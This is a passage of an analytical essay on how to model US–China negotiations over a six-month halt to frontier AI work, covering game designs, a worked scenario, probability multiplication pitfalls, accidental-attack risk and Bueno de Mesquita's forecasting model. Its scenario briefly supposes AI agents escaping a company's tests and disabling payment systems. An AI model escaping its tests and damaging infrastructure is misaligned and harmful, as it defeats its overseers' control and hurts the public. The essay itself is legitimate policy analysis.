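A better experiment would use the same scenario every time and change only how the states are organised. It could begin with both countries negotiating how long the halt agreement would last. If they sign, American intelligence later detects a suspicious training run in China. Each country has four players, and the organisers assign people at random to one of four versions.

| Version | United States | China |
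|---|---|---|
| A | One team with a shared goal | One team with a shared goal |
| B | Four players with different goals | One team with a shared goal |
| C | One team with a shared goal | Four players with different goals |
| D | Four players with different goals | Four players with different goals |

In a divided country, the four players might be the leader, an intelligence chief, the head of an AI company and someone whose consent the deal needs. The united teams would also have four players, so that the organisers don't mistake the effect of group size for the effect of division. Comparing A with B would show what happens when a writer divides only the United States, and comparing B with D would show what that writer misses by treating China as united.

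The organisers would also have to keep each country's overall preferences the same in both versions, so that any difference in results comes from how interests and power are divided, and not from the country as a whole being more hostile to a halt. Suppose a six-month halt is worth 2 points to a united team. In the divided version, it could be worth 6, 4, 2 and −4 to the four players, which also averages 2. If the leader can decide alone and gains from the deal, she will sign it, just as the united team would. If the player who loses 4 points has a veto, there will be no deal unless the others offer him something.

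The researchers should decide which outcomes to measure before the first game. They could record whether the countries sign a halt, how long it lasts, whether either attacks, and how many turns pass between the discovery of the training run and a response. Fixed rules should determine the result of each action, so that a facilitator who believes in bureaucratic politics cannot steer the game to support that view. Someone who does not know which version was played could classify the endings from an anonymised record.

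The models make different predictions about these outcomes. If states act like single actors, all four versions should produce similar results. If the two-level game is right, divided countries should sign fewer deals, but a country with a credible veto at home should sometimes get better terms. To test the bureaucratic-politics model, the organisers could choose at random which official drafts the options. The organisational model would be the hardest to test, because players who have just met have no routines. The organisers could write procedures for them, but the players would not have years of practice in following them.

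Smaller effects take more games to detect. If united countries signed a halt 80 percent of the time and divided ones 40 percent, about 25 games of each version would have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 60 and 40 percent, it would take nearly 100 of each. With eight people in every game, that comparison would require more than 1,500 people. They would probably be students or volunteers, since few senior officials could spare the time, and students may not defend an imaginary budget as fiercely as officials defend a real one.

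RAND could run a smaller test with the officials who already attend its exercises. It could tell half the groups, chosen at random, to pursue the national interest together, and give each participant in the other half a private goal suited to their office, such as protecting an agency's budget. The test would show whether private goals changed the participants' recommendations to the president. It could not show whether division prevents a deal, because nobody would be playing China.

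## One scenario worked through each model

An analyst who cannot recruit enough players to compare the models in games can still work one scenario through each model on paper. In this scenario, AI agents escape from an American company's tests and disable payment systems in the United States and China for two days. Both leaders begin to consider a six-month halt agreement, but each suspects the other of running a secret project, based on signs that could be innocent. American satellites have found a Chinese data centre that uses far more electricity than its owner's business would explain. Chinese intelligence has noticed that several leading American researchers have stopped publishing.

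### The halt agreement under four models

In the single-actor model, the incident pushes each country towards halting, while the suspicions push it towards racing. In Abraham and colleagues' game, a country halts only if it thinks the other is likely enough to comply. An incident that doubled the expected harm from a catastrophe could lower that threshold from two thirds to one third. A country that sees a 50 percent chance of compliance would therefore race before the incident and halt after it. But if the unexplained data centre lowers its estimate to 25 percent, the country races again. The outcome depends on whether each side can check the other's suspected site.

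An analyst using the organisational model would ask who can measure what the leaders want to limit. Trade officials can count chips and energy regulators can read meters, but neither measurement shows whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one for customers. Officials would probably base the limit on something they already count. Companies could then continue any work that the count misses, such as improving models they have already trained.

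In the bureaucratic-politics model, the offer may change before it leaves Washington. Suppose the Pentagon supports the halt only if military projects are exempt. American officials would see the exemption as a concession needed to win the Pentagon's support. Chinese officials, who already suspect a secret military project, would probably take it as confirmation that the project exists.

The two-level game adds the problem of sharing evidence. Xi might privately show the president what the data centre does, and she might believe him. But she could not share the proof with 100 senators without exposing Chinese secrets, so they would still be suspicious when they voted. Xi would have the same difficulty with his security officials.

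| Model | Decisive event | Likely failure | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actor | Each leader judges whether the other country would comply | Neither country opens its suspected site | Better inspections revive the talks |
| Organisational | Agencies choose what to measure | The limit misses the dangerous work | Inspectors fail a trial run, though both governments cooperate |
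| Bureaucratic politics | Officials settle the terms of the offer | Exemptions make the offer look dishonest | The offer changes after a meeting in Washington, with no new Chinese demand |
| Two-level game | Ratifiers vote, or quietly withhold consent | Leaders agree but cannot deliver | A concession to a few holdouts revives the talks |

In practice the causes would be harder to separate, because people who oppose a halt for other reasons can say that they distrust the other country. Negotiators could test for this by offering better inspections first, since anyone who still objects probably has another reason.

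### Putting numbers on it

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. A forecaster who treats each country as one actor gives a working halt a 60 percent chance. She then adds the steps this model leaves out and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries, as single actors, would make and keep a halt | 60% | 60% |
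| Agencies can define and check the limit | 70% | 42% |
| The offer survives internal bargaining | 80% | 34% |
| American ratifiers accept | 60% | 20% |
| Chinese ratifiers accept | 80% | 16% |
| Companies comply | 90% | 15% |

Every step is more likely than not to succeed, but the chance that all of them do is only about 15 percent.

Companies could also halt by themselves. If they did so in 15 percent of the remaining cases, the total would rise to about 27 percent. The 15 percent may be too high, since the companies' pauses in 2026 mostly lasted weeks and this halt has to last six months. The president could also sign a political commitment if the senators refused a treaty. If that worked in half of those cases, and the odds for the last two steps stayed the same, the total would be about 31 percent.

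The forecaster should also check how she reached her first figure. If she based the 60 percent on how often rivals have concluded arms control treaties, it already reflects the need to get past senators and generals. Multiplying it by a further 60 percent for American ratification would count the Senate twice.

Her steps are not independent either, because a severe incident would make nearly all of them easier. Frightened senators would be more willing to ratify, and inspectors would get money and access. Suppose the incident is equally likely to be severe or mild.

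| Step | If severe | If mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries would make and keep a halt | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Agencies can define and check the limit | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| The offer survives internal bargaining | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| American ratifiers accept | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Chinese ratifiers accept | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Companies comply | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| All six | 61% | 2% | 31% |

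The averages match her original figures, yet the chance of an agreed halt is 31 percent, about twice what she got by multiplying them. Multiplication gives the right answer only if she estimated each figure on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. By the time a treaty reaches the Senate in this example, there is an 87 percent chance that the incident was severe, so the chance that the senators accept is 82 percent. She wrote 60 percent because she was still picturing the Senate as it was before anything had happened. This mistake is easy to make because avoiding it requires her to imagine a world where several things she doubted have come true, and then ask what else would be different there.

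A long list of hurdles can lower a forecast just by being long. If she replaces "companies comply" with five companies that each have a 90 percent chance of complying, and treats them as independent, the probability of that step falls to 59 percent, although she has learned nothing new about the companies. Hurdles are also easier to think of than alternative routes, because the committees and agencies already exist, while the informal arrangement that might replace a failed treaty does not.

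People who guess the combined probability without multiplying tend to make the opposite mistake. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes a 1974 passage by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on studies of gamblers. The gamblers overestimated the chance that several events would all happen, apparently because they started from the chance of a single event and adjusted too little. A forecaster could therefore estimate the probability both by feel and by multiplying, then look for the reason the results differ.

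### An attack that neither leader chose

The same suspicions could lead to an attack instead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter a secret project, and they point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. American leaders had time to consider that attack and decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

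In this branch, the cooling fails at a large American data centre a week after a Chinese official has warned of "consequences" if secret work continues. American analysts had put the chance of a Chinese attack that week at 5 percent. They think an attack would cause such a failure 90 percent of the time, and that ordinary faults would cause the same failure in 10 percent of weeks without an attack. These estimates imply about a 32 percent chance that China was responsible. But if the president reads only that the failure is "consistent with sabotage", she may treat China's guilt as nearly certain and retaliate. The Chinese leader, who ordered no attack, would see the retaliation as unprovoked.

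Delegated authority requires a divided government, but a misread warning does not by itself, since a single actor can also have bad information. Leaders sometimes give military units permission in advance to respond to an attack, because they fear that an order from the top would come too late. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without asking Moscow, and some of Kennedy's advisers took it as a deliberate escalation by Khrushchev.

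Small risks of this kind add up. Suppose each country has a 10 percent chance of a serious data-centre failure in any month, a 20 percent chance of mistaking it for an attack, and a 25 percent chance that a unit then responds without asking the leader. The combined risk is 0.5 percent per country per month, or about 6 percent for two countries over six months. If tension doubles the last two figures, the six-month risk is about 22 percent. Here too, the probabilities rise together, since leaders are most likely to let units respond without asking when everyone already expects an attack.

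Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to particular acts, and to allow some transparency into data centres. Transparency would help with the cooling failure, because engineers could show what had broken. Clear warnings between leaders would do less to restrain a unit that can act alone. The leaders could withdraw its permission to do so, but their rivals might then find the threat of sabotage less convincing.

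### Bueno de Mesquita's model

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps assumes that each official or agency either stops the deal or does not. Bueno de Mesquita's expected-utility model, the main forecasting method that models domestic players one by one, instead lets players push each other into changing position. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) lists the original version's three inputs for each player as position, potential influence and salience (the priority the player gives the issue).

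Scholz, Calbert and Smith's *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* reproduces a table of Bueno de Mesquita's data on how many years European governments wanted to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. The table groups the governments by position and gives each group's total weight, which is the sum of each government's influence multiplied by its salience.

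| Preferred delay | Governments | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 24.8 |
| 7 years | Greece, Belgium, Ireland | 9.3 |
| 10 years | France, Italy, United Kingdom | 33.6 |

The model first finds the weighted median, the position with no more than half the total weight on either side. Here the median is 7 years, but it would have been 10 if Greece's salience had been 60 instead of 70. The weighted average would have stayed at about 7.4 years.

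Each player then considers whether to challenge each of the others. Let s be the rival's salience, which the model treats as the chance that it resists, and p the challenger's chance of winning if it does, allowing for support from third parties. With W as the value of winning and L as the value of losing, a challenge is worth

s × [p × W + (1 − p) × L] + (1 − s) × W

The player compares this with waiting, when the rival may stay put or drift towards the median. Suppose the Pentagon wants a military exemption from the halt and the Commerce Department opposes it. The Pentagon has a 40 percent chance of winning a fight, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and waiting is worth 0.6. If Commerce's salience is 0.5, a challenge is worth 0.7, so the Pentagon challenges. If Commerce's salience is 0.9, a challenge is worth 0.46, so the Pentagon waits. A weaker agency can therefore win if the stronger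 one is busy with something else.

The model goes through every pair of players, moves those that give way, and repeats. The newer version in the 2011 article adds a fourth input, how much each player prefers an agreement to standing firm. Players in this version are also unsure whether a rival would rather coerce or compromise, and whether that rival would fight back. They revise these beliefs as they bargain.

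Its best-known result, from Feder's evaluations at the CIA, is an accuracy of about 90 percent in more than 1,700 cases. He told the Hoover Institution that the agency had recorded the forecasts before the events. Kesten Green, who studies forecasting, objected that the experts who supplied the data had done as well. Bueno de Mesquita replied that the model was more precise, hitting what Feder called the bull's eye about 60 percent of the time, twice as often as the experts. But he conceded that it is unclear what the 90 percent means, because most of the evaluations do not explain how they measured accuracy.

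The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has tested experts' political forecasts, argued for independent scoring in his 2009 review *Reading tarot on K Street*. He noted that 90 percent accuracy is no achievement when predicting that it will not rain in Phoenix, and asked whether the model did better than averaging. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita answered that the questions had been hard, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, and that journals had accepted hundreds of his forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

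He also used data from 1980 to predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year to 2008. Predictions that assumed no change were more accurate in the 1980s, and those from his newer model were more accurate after 1990. This is weaker evidence than a real forecast, because he built that model after most of the changes had happened.

Tetlock had a point about averaging. Across 162 European Union decisions, the original model missed the outcome by an average of about 30 points on a 100-point scale. The average of the players' starting positions, weighted by influence and salience, missed by 22.5. The newer model missed by 22.8, though it lacked data for its fourth input. On nine issues with complete data, the newer model missed by 8.9 points and the weighted average by 11.8, but that is a small sample.

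Bueno de Mesquita defends his models by saying he designed them for competitive bargaining, whereas European governments meet repeatedly and trade favours. This limits the method's use for the halt agreement, because a president seeking 67 senators' votes would also be trading favours.

Outsiders have also found the original model hard to check. Bueno de Mesquita had not published the code, so Scholz and colleagues had to reconstruct the model from several publications, correcting apparent errors. They reproduced his results fairly closely but found no public account of how he collected data from experts. He has since let students and researchers use versions of the newer model.

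### When to divide a state

Each additional player requires another guess about what someone would do, and people are bad at these guesses. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* describes a test in which people forecast decisions in real conflicts by thinking through each party's role. Naval postgraduate students, counted as experts, were right 31 percent of the time and novices 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for chance. Acting out the roles seems to work better. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) found that role-players forecast six conflicts more accurately than game theorists, who in turn did better than people using unaided judgement. Most scenario writers work alone, so they have good reason to limit the number of players.

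A scenario writer should divide a state into separate actors only where a named body could block, delay or redirect the decision. The Senate could block a halt treaty, the Pentagon could delay inspectors, and the agency that drafts the limit could redirect it towards something harmless. The writer can leave out China's National People's Congress because it follows the party leadership.

The set of actors may need to change within a single scenario. The attack branch no longer needs the Senate, but it does need the officials who interpret the cooling failure and any unit with permission to respond. If the president simply walks out of the talks, "the United States walks out" is accurate enough.

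The writer should also be able to say what power the body has and how using it would change the ending. On the Chinese side, she often won't know who has that power. Inventing a faction would hide her ignorance, so she could instead write one version in which Xi's order settles the matter and another in which a security agency keeps the inspectors out, and say how likely she thinks each is.
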